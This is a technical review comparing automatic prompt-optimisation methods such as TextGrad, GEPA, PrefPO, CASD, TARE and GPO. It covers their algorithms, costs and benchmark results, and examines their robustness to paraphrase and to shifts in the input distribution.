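*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends ProTeGi's written criticism to systems with many connected parts. With a single prompt, TextGrad takes the same three steps as the optimiser that Melcer and colleagues tested: it criticises the answer, then criticises the prompt, then writes a new prompt. In a longer pipeline, it passes the criticism back one connection at a time. If one part feeds several later parts, TextGrad collects criticism from all of them before changing that part. A later version, *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*.

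Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested TextGrad on prompts by having GPT-4o criticise and rewrite prompts for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each of the 12 rounds used three training questions, and the program adopted a new prompt only if it improved accuracy on a validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. A DSPy search for good demonstrations matched TextGrad on the last two tasks but reached only 84.9% on counting. The optimised mathematics prompt includes instructions to restate the problem, explain each calculation and check the work.

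Yuksekgonul and colleagues also argue that prompt optimisation saves money, because a company pays once to optimise the prompt and can then run a cheap model in place of an expensive one. But the same reasoning weakens the objection to testing paraphrases, since those tests also add to the one-off cost, which matters less the more requests the prompt serves.

### GEPA: learning from the record of each run

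Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from the observation that a score throws away most of what happened in a run. A program that fails to compile may earn a score of zero, but the compiler's error message explains why. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives such messages to the optimiser model along with the execution trace, which is the record of the task model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. It works as follows:

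1. Split the training data into a feedback set, for finding faults, and a Pareto set, for comparing candidates. Score the seed prompt on every example in the Pareto set.
2. Pick a candidate to improve, by the method described below. If the system has several prompts, revise them in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set, and collect the traces, scores and written feedback.
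4. Ask the optimiser model to work out which parts of the prompt led to the successes and failures, and to write a new version.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. Discard it unless its average score is higher.
6. Score each surviving version on the whole Pareto set and add it to the pool.
7. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average score on the Pareto set.

The seed prompt for one step of a HotPotQA system only told the model to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA expanded it into about a page of advice on finding the missing document. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region.

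#### Choosing which candidate to improve

Always improving the candidate with the best average can leave a search stuck on one approach. GEPA therefore gives a chance to any candidate that does best on at least one example, unless another candidate makes it redundant. Suppose the pool has three candidates and the Pareto set has five questions:

| Candidate | Questions answered correctly | Accuracy |
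|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |
| Q | 1, 5 | 40% |
| R | 1, 2 | 40% |

GEPA first finds the prompts that score highest on each question. P, Q and R tie on question 1, P and R tie on question 2, P alone leads on questions 3 and 4, and Q alone leads on question 5. GEPA then removes R, because P does at least as well on every question and better on some. P is a top scorer on four questions and Q on two, so GEPA picks P with probability 4/6 and Q with probability 2/6. Q stays in the selection because something in it works on question 5, and improving it may lead to a prompt that solves all five.

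Agrawal and colleagues tested Pareto selection on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of GEPA the same. It raised the average score by 12.4 points over the unoptimised system, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best candidate and 5.1 for a ProTeGi-style beam of four.

#### The headline results

The main experiments covered six tasks, including multi-step question answering, mathematics and following detailed instructions. The average scores were:

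| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model instead of its prompt. A rollout is one run of the system on one input, plus the scoring of its output. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used 3,936 on average and scored higher on five of the six tasks. GRPO scored higher only on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

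A variant of GEPA also merges prompts from different lines of descent. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's to 52.4.

### PrefPO: comparing two sets of outputs

PrefPO needs fewer labels than these methods. In each round it runs two prompts drawn at random from a pool. A language model compares the outputs against criteria written in plain English, picks the better set and gives a reason. It doesn't see the prompts, so it can't favour one for sounding better. The optimiser model then rewrites the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. After 15 rounds, PrefPO returns the prompt with the highest accuracy on a validation set. If there is no validation set, it returns a prompt that reliably meets the criteria.

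On nine BBH tasks with GPT-4o, PrefPO averaged 87.5%, MIPROv2 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%. The leading methods' scores on each task were mostly within one standard deviation of each other. Without labelled training examples, PrefPO's average fell to 83.9%, still well above GPT-4o's 71.3% with no optimisation.

Singhal and colleagues also examined whether people could read and maintain the prompts. They used 148 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times the original length on average, and PrefPO's to 4.7 times. Some prompts also changed the request to make it easier to satisfy, such as one that replaced "at least 50" sentences with "exactly 65". A language model flagged such "prompt hacking" in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts,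 so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the rates.

Asking PrefPO's optimiser model to make minimal changes kept the prompts to 2.2 times their original length. However, the share of requests satisfied in all 20 runs fell from 82.4% to 75.7%, although the confidence intervals overlap. If nobody will read or edit the prompt, keeping it shorter doesn't justify that drop. Singhal and colleagues themselves write that PrefPO may be less suitable when accuracy is the only aim and the prompt's content doesn't matter.

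### Coding agents that analyse all the runs at once

In Coding-Agent Skill Distillation (CASD), Singh and colleagues replace the search with a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. They give the agent a file of past runs and ask it to write a better prompt. The agent chooses how to analyse the runs.

ProTeGi and GEPA base each edit on a small sample of errors, whereas a coding agent can count events across all the runs. On a set of telecoms support tasks, one such agent found that the task model had made up an argument for an identity lookup in 16 of 50 runs. Some tickets also required a payment, but no run called the payment tool. Reading a single failed run would probably not reveal this, because a missing call leaves nothing in the run to notice.

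The experiments used GPT-5.4-mini as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5 as the optimiser model. When every method had the same limited data, CASD produced these accuracies:

| Benchmark | No optimisation | GEPA | CASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Telecoms customer service | 19.2% | 17.5% | 39.2% |
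| Spreadsheet editing | 39.3% | 60.7% | 51.3% |

Each test set had only 40 or 50 tasks, so a single run has a standard error of about seven points. The comparison also favours CASD, because it gave the search methods no separate validation data, which they benefit from. When Singh and colleagues supplied such data, GEPA led on retail (46.7%) and spreadsheets (56.7%). SkillOpt, another search method that tests each edit before accepting it, led on telecoms (44.2%). CASD stayed ahead only on the household tasks, for which the researchers reused the earlier results.

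Producing a CASD prompt cost only about $1.60, which supports the argument for optimising again when the model changes. CASD never scores its new prompt, so it has no existing test that an engineer could add paraphrases to.

### What else has entered the objective

*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager et al., 2026) reviews optimisers that pursue other objectives besides performance. These include prompt length, security, writing style, emotional tone and perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model), but not stability under paraphrase. In the paper, a "robust" set of prompts is one whose results hold up on new test examples, not under new wordings.

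Their own method, MO-CAPO, optimises accuracy and running cost together. It computes the cost of answering one input as

cost = w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens

The weights come from the prices of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For GPT-OSS-120B, they were $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.49 per million output tokens. MO-CAPO returns several prompts for the user to choose from, instead of fixing a trade-off between accuracy and cost in advance. It leaves out any prompt if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

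Adding cost to the objective in MO-CAPO did little harm to accuracy. Büssing and colleagues compared the most accurate prompt from each method in 12 combinations of model and task. MO-CAPO ranked second on average, behind its accuracy-focused predecessor CAPO and ahead of GEPA, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. This suggests that a second objective need not reduce accuracy much, though stability might conflict with accuracy more than cost does.

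Removing the price of input tokens from the objective more than doubled the number of input tokens on a mathematics task and more than tripled it on a task of spotting subjective sentences, because the objective no longer penalised long prompts. Stability could also suffer when the objective omits it, but the analogy is imperfect. Adding instructions and examples lengthens a prompt and often raises accuracy, whereas making a prompt fragile has no such obvious benefit.

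Optimisers took up cost before stability because measuring cost requires no extra runs. Every accuracy test already shows how many tokens the model read and wrote, whereas measuring paraphrase stability means running the model again under each new wording.

### The methods compared

| Method | How candidates arise | What is scored | Generates paraphrases? | Scores paraphrase stability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
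| ProTeGi | Edits based on written criticism of errors | F1 or accuracy | Yes, as extra candidates | No |
| MIPRO | Combinations of proposed instructions and demonstrations | Average task score | No | No |
| TextGrad | Edits based on criticism passed back through the system | Validation accuracy | No | No |
| GEPA | Edits based on traces and feedback; optional merging | Average task score | No | No |
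| GRACE | Edits based on successes and failures; occasional compression | Validation score | No | No |
| PrefPO | Rewrites of the losing prompt in a comparison | Preference between outputs, then validation accuracy or pass rate | No, though it writes a variant if it starts with one prompt | No, but one benchmark uses 20 reruns of the same prompt |
| MO-CAPO | Combination and alteration of prompts by a model | Task score and token cost | Rewrites instructions, but only as new candidates | No |
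| CASD | One analysis of past runs by a coding agent | Nothing new; the agent reads past rewards | No | No |

### What testing paraphrases would cost

GEPA already uses most of its rollouts for validation. Agrawal and colleagues report that the search needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results. Scoring three paraphrases of every candidate alongside the original would quadruple the validation work, so with a fixed budget the search could fully score only about a quarter as many candidates.

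MO-CAPO stops testing weak prompts early, so it used about 90 examples per candidate on average, compared with 300 for a baseline without early stopping. This let it try up to 5.7 times as many candidates, and it found better combinations of accuracy and cost than the baseline in 8 of 12 settings. Testing every candidate's paraphrases would require more evaluations per candidate, so a search with the same evaluation budget could try fewer candidates.

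An engineer could instead test paraphrases of only the last few candidates. Testing three paraphrases of each of four finalists on 300 examples would take 3,600 runs. That is nearly as many as GEPA's average search, but it adds less than half a per cent to the total number of runs if the prompt goes on to handle a million requests. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against testing paraphrases throughout the search than against testing them at the end. It is also stronger for prompts that see little use and for systems in which each run is slow or expensive.

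The price of optimising again also varies. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, GEPA cost between $0.74 and $4.50 per prompt, while SkillOpt cost between $13.90 and $74.70. A team also needs labelled examples or a working test environment each time, unless it uses a method such as CASD or PrefPO that can work without them.

Optimising again seems worthwhile after a change of model. GEPA prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points when reused unchanged, but optimising directly for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12.2. Optimising again helps with a new model only if the team knows that the model has changed, and it doesn't protect against a loss of accuracy when a colleague later rewords the prompt.

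### Stability as a side effect

Some of these methods may produce fairly stable prompts without measuring stability. GRACE shows its optimiser model three successes along with three failures, so that fixing an error is less likely to disturb what already works. After five rejected edits in a row, it compresses the prompt, merging repeated points and replacing narrow rules with general ones. The more general prompt may depend less on particular phrases.

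MIPRO's demonstrations could help in another way, because they stay the same when someone rewords the instruction and still show the model what to do. GEPA's long prompts offer some protection through repetition. The HotPotQA prompt, for instance, warns several times against just repeating the original question, so a clumsy rewording of one warning would leave the others in place. However, repetition uses more tokens, and GRACE's compression and MO-CAPO's cost objective both tend to remove it. None of the three methods' experiments compares paraphrases of the final prompts, so these benefits remain plausible guesses.

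In a separate experiment, GEPA searched for harmful changes to a prompt by reversing the reward. The goal was to lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 while keeping all the information needed for the task. GEPA inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between the instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Adding trivia changes a prompt more than paraphrasing does, and an ordinary edit is unlikely to do as much damage as one found by a deliberate search. But the instructions for the task and the answer format were still there, and GEPA's standard objective would not have measured this risk.

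## The case for scoring paraphrases during the search

An optimiser that scores only one wording of each candidate can choose a prompt whose close paraphrases perform much worse. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced OPRO, reports such differences for an older model, Google's PaLM 2-L. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two.

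TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving), the optimiser Wan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, instead ranks a prompt by the score of its worst sampled paraphrase. This should protect anyone who later rewords the prompt. It could also help people who never reword it, because a prompt whose paraphrases also score well is less likely to owe its own score to a lucky match between its exact words and the examples. Testing paraphrases would then be worthwhile even if nobody ever used them, contrary to the argument for optimising accuracy alone.

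### Sharp and flat prompts

TARE adapts an idea from the training of neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until the loss reaches a minimum. The minimum is "sharp" if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and "flat" if it hardly matters. Since the 1990s, researchers have linked flat minima to better performance on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, looks for flat minima by solving

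min over w of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) ]

where w stands for the weights, e for a change to them, and ρ for the largest change allowed. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

TARE replaces the weights with a prompt p and the altered weights with a nearby prompt p′:

min over p of [ max over p′ in B(p, ρ) of L(p′) ]

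B(p, ρ) is the set of prompts within distance ρ of p. If the loss is the error rate, minimising the worst loss in this set is the same as maximising worst-case accuracy. Textual sharpness is the worst loss in the set minus the loss of p.

TARE minimises the worst loss among a prompt's paraphrases, which is different from minimising sharpness. Suppose one prompt scores 90% and its worst paraphrase 80%, while another prompt scores 70% and its worst paraphrase 69%. The second prompt is much flatter, but the first does better on TARE's objective because 80% is higher than 69%. This is sensible, since consistency across wordings is of little use if the prompt performs badly in all of them.

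Researchers still disagree about why SAM works. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without SAM and other common training aids. The networks trained with these aids often ended up in sharper minima than those trained without them, yet they did better on new images and were more robust. SAM's benefits therefore need not come from flatness. By the same reasoning, an accurate prompt from TARE is not necessarily flat.

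Sharpness also depends on how distance is defined. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Dinh and colleagues that rewriting a network's weights without changing the function it computes can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp under some standard measures. Prompts have no standard measure of distance. In their September 2025 preprint, Wan and colleagues suggest counting edited tokens, comparing numerical representations of meaning, or accepting certain families of rewrites. In the ICLR version, a language model judges how far apart two prompts are.

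### One round on the counting task

Wan and colleagues explain TARE with their prompt for a "helpful counting assistant", which ends with "Think step by step and then provide only the final numerical answer". One round works as follows:

1. Ask a generator model for three paraphrases of the current prompt, and run each of them on three training questions.
2. Pick the paraphrase with the highest loss. This might be the version that says "tally" instead of "count".
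3. Show the optimiser model the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, the losses of both, and a written criticism of the paraphrase's answers. Ask for a new version of the current prompt that fixes the problem, keeps what already works, and holds up better under similar changes.
4. Generate three paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the new version. Run all six on the training questions, and keep the prompt whose worst paraphrase does better.
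5. Find the worst paraphrase of the prompt just kept, using the current batch of training questions, and run it on the validation set. Accept the update only if this paraphrase beats the previous round's worst one by a set margin, which may be zero. After a rejection, sample more paraphrases or keep them closer to the prompt.

The third step resembles ProTeGi's criticism of errors, except that the errors come from a paraphrase. Wan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a search choosing between "Count the items below", which may score well but fail when reworded, and "List the items one by one and count them", which stays accurate when reworded. They give no measured scores for either prompt. The second prompt also tells the model how to count, so a search based only on accuracy might well select it too.

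Three questions may be too few to identify the worst paraphrase. Suppose two paraphrases each have a true accuracy of 90%, a third has 70%, and their errors are independent. The third would make more errors than either of the others only about 44% of the time.

Three paraphrases are also too few to find the worst wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18 with one paraphrase of each query. Counting only the worst of three paraphrases lowered the average to 17.48, and the worst of ten lowered it to 9.93. The drop should be smaller for TARE, which uses the same paraphrase for every question instead of picking the worst one for each, but its worst-case figure is still likely to be too optimistic.

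The acceptance rule has another weakness. If TARE keeps paraphrases closer to the prompt after a rejection, the worst paraphrase it finds next will tend to be milder. That paraphrase may then score higher than the earlier one because the test has become easier, even if the prompt is no better.

### What the extra runs cost

The paraphrase tests take fewer runs than one might expect. Write K for the number of paraphrases in the first step, M for the number of new versions the optimiser model proposes, K̃ for the number of paraphrases per prompt in the fourth step, and b for the number of training questions. The number of task-model calls per round is

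[K + (M + 1)K̃] × b

Wan and colleagues set K = 3, M = 1, K̃ = 3 and b = 3. Each round therefore runs nine prompts on three questions, which takes 27 calls, or 324 over 12 rounds. TARE also gives the optimiser model the current prompt's loss. Computing that loss would add three calls a round, for a total of 360, unless TARE reuses earlier results. An accuracy-only search that runs one prompt on three questions in each round needs 36 calls over 12 rounds.

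Validation takes more task-model calls than either. The counting task has 100 validation questions, and TARE runs only the worst paraphrase on them. Testing the first worst paraphrase and one more in each round takes about 1,300 calls, which brings TARE's total to around 1,624. TextGrad would also need about 1,300 validation calls to check its seed prompt and 12 revisions, for a total of about 1,336. By this count, TARE uses about 22% more calls than TextGrad. On GSM8K, which has 300 validation questions, the difference shrinks to about 7%.

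TARE therefore avoids most of the runs needed to validate every candidate's paraphrases, because it judges them on very few questions and validates only one. It could test more paraphrases, since using ten instead of three at both steps would bring the training runs to 1,080, still fewer than the validation runs. TARE also needs additional calls to the stronger models that write paraphrases and revisions, and those calls may cost more than the task-model calls.

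### ATARE: changing some parts more than others

Some parts of a prompt are more fragile than others. A new persona for the assistant may have no effect, but a small change to the output format can make every answer unreadable to the scoring program. ATARE, the adaptive version of TARE, therefore makes small changes to sensitive parts and larger changes to the rest.

In the preprint, ATARE learns how sensitive each part is. For each part j, it finds the largest rise in loss, sⱼ, among the sampled paraphrases that changed that part. It then updates the part's weight:

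wⱼ ← (1 − α)wⱼ + αsⱼ

and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The chance of editing a part is proportional to (1/wⱼ)^β, so a heavier part changes less often.

Suppose the prompt has a format rule, a reasoning instruction and a persona, each with a starting weight of 1/3. Rewording each one raises the loss by 2/3, 1/3 and 0 respectively. If α is 0.5, the new weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. With β = 1, ATARE would then make 18% of its edits to the format rule, 27% to the reasoning instruction and 55% to the persona.

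In the ICLR version, Wan and colleagues replace the learned weights with a fixed order. A language model sorts the prompt into constraints, such as the format rule; methods, such as thinking step by step; and style, such as the persona. ATARE treats constraints as the most sensitive and style as the least. The abstract still describes the weights as learned, and the main results are identical in both versions. Wan and colleagues evidently did not repeat the experiments after changing the description, so it is unclear which procedure produced the results.

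The fixed order avoids estimating sensitivity from a few paraphrases on three questions, an estimate that would be very noisy. But the order can be wrong for a particular prompt. The three PaLM 2-L instructions are all about method, and accuracy varied by 22 points among them. Learned weights could adapt to such a case.

Both versions of ATARE steer the search away from the changes most likely to cause failures. This helps preserve the prompt's meaning, but it also makes the worst sampled paraphrase milder. A prompt could therefore look more stable under ATARE than under TARE only because ATARE tested it less harshly.

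### Results against TextGrad and Revolve

Wan and colleagues compared TARE and ATARE with TextGrad and with Revolve, an optimiser that also tracks how the task model's responses change from round to round. They used GSM8K and three BBH tasks: counting objects, working out when someone was free from a list of their activities, and tracking five objects through a series of swaps. Five task models took part, and either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the revisions, which gives 40 combinations. Each figure here is an average over the five task models and both optimiser models:

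| Task | Test questions | TextGrad | Revolve | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 100 | 88.0% | 89.0% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| Temporal sequences | 100 | 90.6% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 100 | 79.7% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

Averaging over the four tasks instead shows how the results varied by task model:

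| Task model | TextGrad | Revolve | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 88.4% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4% | 78.5% | 81.3% | 84.6% |

The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B on shuffled objects when Claude wrote the revisions, where TextGrad reached 64.5% and ATARE 78.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the five task models, had the least room to improve and gained about one point on average. It scored 99% on shuffled objects with every method and with the unoptimised prompt. All five models are now old.

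Many of the individual differences are too small to be strong evidence that one prompt is better. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. When two prompts answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference depends on how many answers change. If a new prompt corrects seven answers and gets three others wrong that were previously right, its four-point gain has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

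The overall pattern is more convincing, because TARE and ATARE each beat TextGrad in 36 of the 40 combinations and tied in the other four. The combinations share test questions, so they are not independent, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent result. The evidence that ATARE improves on TARE is weaker, since ATARE won in 24 combinations, tied in nine and lost in seven.

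The size of the advantage is less certain. When Wan and colleagues ran TextGrad themselves, with GPT-4o revising prompts for GPT-3.5, it reached 88.0% on object counting. The original TextGrad paper had reported 91.9% with the same pair of models, number of rounds and data split. TARE's 90.2% and ATARE's 91.0% in this setting are both below that figure.

Separate optimisation runs can also produce very different prompts. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) ran GEPA on hard arithmetic problems with five random seeds, and the resulting accuracies on the same 50 test questions had a standard deviation of seven points. Many of the scores from Wan and colleagues are probably averages of several runs, because they include fractions of a percentage point that a single run on 100 questions could not produce. The results table omits the number of runs and the spread between them.

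### No test on fresh paraphrases

Wan and colleagues claim in the abstract of their published paper that their methods produce "prompts that preserve accuracy under paraphrasing". Their experiments don't test this. Every score in the main results, in both the preprint and the ICLR version, is the accuracy of the final prompt as written. Testing the claim would require rewording the finished prompts from TARE and TextGrad and comparing how much accuracy each lost.

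Wan and colleagues also do not report textual sharpness. They conclude that TARE and ATARE consistently reduce the "textual sharpness gap", and their method section refers to an earlier definition of it. But the earlier section defines only the worst-case loss, and they report no measurement of the gap. The additional experiments, which remove parts of the method, substitute weaker models or change the number of paraphrases, also measure ordinary accuracy.

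TARE may well produce more stable prompts, because it selects for stability, if only roughly. The experiments support a different and perhaps more surprising claim, that scoring paraphrases during the search did not reduce accuracy under the original wording and probably raised it. Scoring paraphrases could therefore benefit even a team that never rewords its prompts.

Avoiding fragile wordings is only one possible reason for the gain. TARE also runs nine times as many prompts on the training questions as a search that tries one prompt per round, and it gives the optimiser model a second version of the prompt to learn from.

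The tests on Llama 3.1 8B help a little to separate these explanations. Accuracy fell when Wan and colleagues removed the search for the worst paraphrase, the optimiser model's access to both losses, or the worst-case validation. But it fell only slightly when they used one or two paraphrases instead of three at either step and kept three at the other. With a single paraphrase in the first step, there is no worst one to find, so the optimiser model learns from a random rewording. Giving the optimiser model any rewording may therefore matter more than giving it the worst one. A fairer comparison would give TextGrad the same number of runs, and another useful test would have TARE revise from a random paraphrase throughout.

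Few later optimisers have taken up the idea. Kolbeinsson and colleagues' clinical optimiser scores paraphrases during its search, but penalises the average flip rate instead of the worst loss. They also describe a system by Chen and colleagues that optimises for "prompt stability", meaning consistent responses when the same prompt runs again. MAGE, Singh's optimiser built on GEPA, optimises for brevity and safety as well as accuracy, but does not test paraphrases. Singh also treats stability as important, but measures it as variation between optimisation runs.

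### Deciding what counts as a paraphrase

The worst-case objective makes sense only if every prompt in the neighbourhood gives the model the same instructions. Wan and colleagues print an example that does not meet this condition. The original prompt tells the model to answer a reasoning question, think step by step, and put a number on the last line. The altered version keeps the question and the format but leaves out "Think step by step", so it is not a paraphrase.

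The altered version did no harm in this example. Both prompts have their losses on the three questions listed as "1, 1, 1". The only answer shown is a correct count of four animals in a list that also includes fruit, so a 1 seems to mean a correct answer despite the label. The optimiser model was therefore asked to repair a failure that had apparently not occurred.

TARE's instructions to the generator model make omissions like this possible. They require minor changes that preserve the core intent, but they also allow the model to "add/remove a few descriptive words" and ask for versions that may perform worse. They specify the number of versions but not the distance ρ, so the limit in the mathematical objective becomes a general request for small changes. ATARE's instructions go further and allow a completely new persona or a different order of reasoning steps.

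Searching for the worst case makes such mistakes more serious, because a rewording that changes the task will often score badly, and TARE then selects it. Suppose each generated version has a 10% chance of changing the task, and those that do always score worst. The chance that TARE selects one of them is 27% with three versions and 65% with ten. Sampling more paraphrases gives a better estimate of the worst case only if they all keep the original meaning.

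A looser neighbourhood can still be useful. Most of the prompt changes that Tafreshipour and colleagues found on GitHub added, removed or altered content, so a prompt that still works after losing an instruction may be better suited to real editing. Trying versions with parts missing could also show the optimiser model which instructions matter, and so contribute to TARE's accuracy gains. But a single worst-case score cannot distinguish robustness to missing instructions from stability under paraphrase.

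A stricter approach checks each paraphrase before using it. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts. Two other models independently compared each rewrite with the original, judging separately whether the meaning was the same, the task's constraints were intact, the English was natural, and the wording had really changed. The final comparison covered 262 prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models tested. A check like this would probably have rejected the version without "Think step by step".

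Checking that the wording has really changed matters because a paraphrase that alters almost nothing will pass any test of meaning. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares models that write paraphrases and finds that some preserve meaning well but vary the wording little, while others vary it more but drift from the meaning. Its own generator is trained in two stages. The first improves how well it preserves meaning but slightly reduces variety. The second rewards paraphrases that expose factual inconsistencies in another model, but only if they preserve the meaning. TARE could use such a generator without changing the rest of its search.

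According to *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), prompting a strong model is a poor way to construct the worst-case paraphrase, because the prompt gives little control over how far the result moves from the original. Its method changes the model's internal representation of a query instead of the text, with a mathematical constraint to limit the change in meaning. This requires access to the model's internals, so it would not work with the commercial models that TARE can optimise prompts for.

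## The case for robustness to new inputs rather than new wording

Even if a company never edits its prompt, the prompt's accuracy can fall because the inputs change. A prompt for sorting customer complaints may have to handle complaints about new products, from customers who write differently, or with many typing errors. Testing paraphrases of the prompt on last year's complaints would not measure how well it handles these changes. On this view, the optimiser should keep the instruction fixed and vary the data.

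Optimising a prompt for accuracy on one set of examples can make the problem worse. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for a counting task. Listing the items one by one before giving the total helps with any input, while counting tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes appear. An optimiser that reacts to individual errors can fill a prompt with narrow rules like the tomato rule. The prompt may still do well on new examples from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different ones.

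Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as

I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

where a rule's scope is how relevant it is, on average, across the inputs. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 scores 20, and an 800-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 scores 480. Nobody can measure scope directly, so their optimiser, TextReg, never computes this number. It uses a language model to discard criticisms that look specific to one example, and to check whether each edit has made the rules narrower. On shifted reasoning tasks it beat TextGrad by up to 11.8 points.

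### GPO: using inputs that nobody has labelled

TextReg uses no information about future inputs. A running service, however, continually collects new inputs, usually unlabelled. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents Generalised Prompt Optimisation (GPO), which is designed for this situation.

A prompt tuned on one dataset can score lower on another dataset for the same task than a prompt tuned on that second dataset. When APE was used to tune prompts for GPT-3.5, those tuned on Yelp reviews scored 78.4% on product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, compared with 85.1% for prompts tuned on Flipkart. The gap was far larger on DROP, a reading test. Prompts tuned on questions with numerical answers had an F1 of 20.1 on questions answered with a phrase, compared with 63.1 for prompts tuned on phrase-answer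 questions.

Other shifts did little harm. Prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another lost less than a point when moved from MNLI to ANLI, a deliberately harder dataset. On SocialIQA, prompts tuned on OpenbookQA scored higher than prompts tuned on SocialIQA itself (79.9% versus 75.6%), perhaps because OpenbookQA's questions are more varied.

GPO starts from a labelled source group and an unlabelled target group:

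1. Ask a model to write several prompts, each from a different subset of the source examples.
2. Run all these prompts on each target input and take the most common answer as its label. Discard the input if too few prompts agree. With six prompts and a threshold of 0.83, five must agree.
3. Mix the source examples with the newly labelled target examples in equal numbers, and run APE on the mixture.

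The final search therefore maximises roughly the average accuracy on the two groups, with guessed labels for one of them. These are the target-group scores of the single best prompt from each method:

| Source → target | APE | ProTeGi | GPO | APE with true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Flipkart | 78.4% | 74.7% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| SocialIQA → OpenbookQA | 71.2% | 72.4% | 78.7% | 80.1% |
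| DROP numbers → phrases (F1) | 20.1 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

Scores on the source groups stayed within about a point of APE's. But much of the gain on the first two targets didn't need the guessed labels. Showing APE the unlabelled inputs gave 80.3% on Flipkart and 77.5% on OpenbookQA. GPO did better on Flipkart, at 84.5%, when all its final prompts voted on each answer, though voting multiplies the number of model calls per request.

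Prompts can agree on a wrong label when they all make the same mistake, so their agreement is not reliable evidence that the label is correct. On the DROP phrases, only 3.7% of the guessed labels were correct even after filtering, and a simple human-written prompt scored 37.1, well above GPO.

### DRO-InstructZero: the worst mixture within a set distance

GPO needs a sample of the new inputs. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, instead prepares for a range of possible distributions:

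max over p of [ min over Q in U of the average score of p under Q ]

U is a "ball" containing every distribution within a set distance of a reference distribution. Suppose there are two kinds of input, equally common in the reference. One prompt scores 90% on the easier kind and 60% on the harder kind, and another scores 78% and 70%. The first has the higher average on the reference, 75% to 74%. But if U allows the harder kind to rise to 60% of the inputs, the second has the higher worst-case average, 73.2% to 72%.

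DRO-InstructZero builds on InstructZero, which searches over short lists of numbers instead of text. An open model, Vicuna, turns each list and five worked examples into an instruction, and ChatGPT tries the instruction on 20 validation examples. A statistical model then predicts which list to try next. DRO-InstructZero changes the last step by choosing the list with the best predicted score under the least favourable weights.

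In the experiments, those weights apply to two tasks sampled in each round. The search therefore guards against a change in the mix of tasks, which differs from a change in the users or topics within one task. The algorithm then returns the instruction with the highest ordinary validation score, so the final choice isn't robust. With 20 examples and a true accuracy of 75%, that score has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points.

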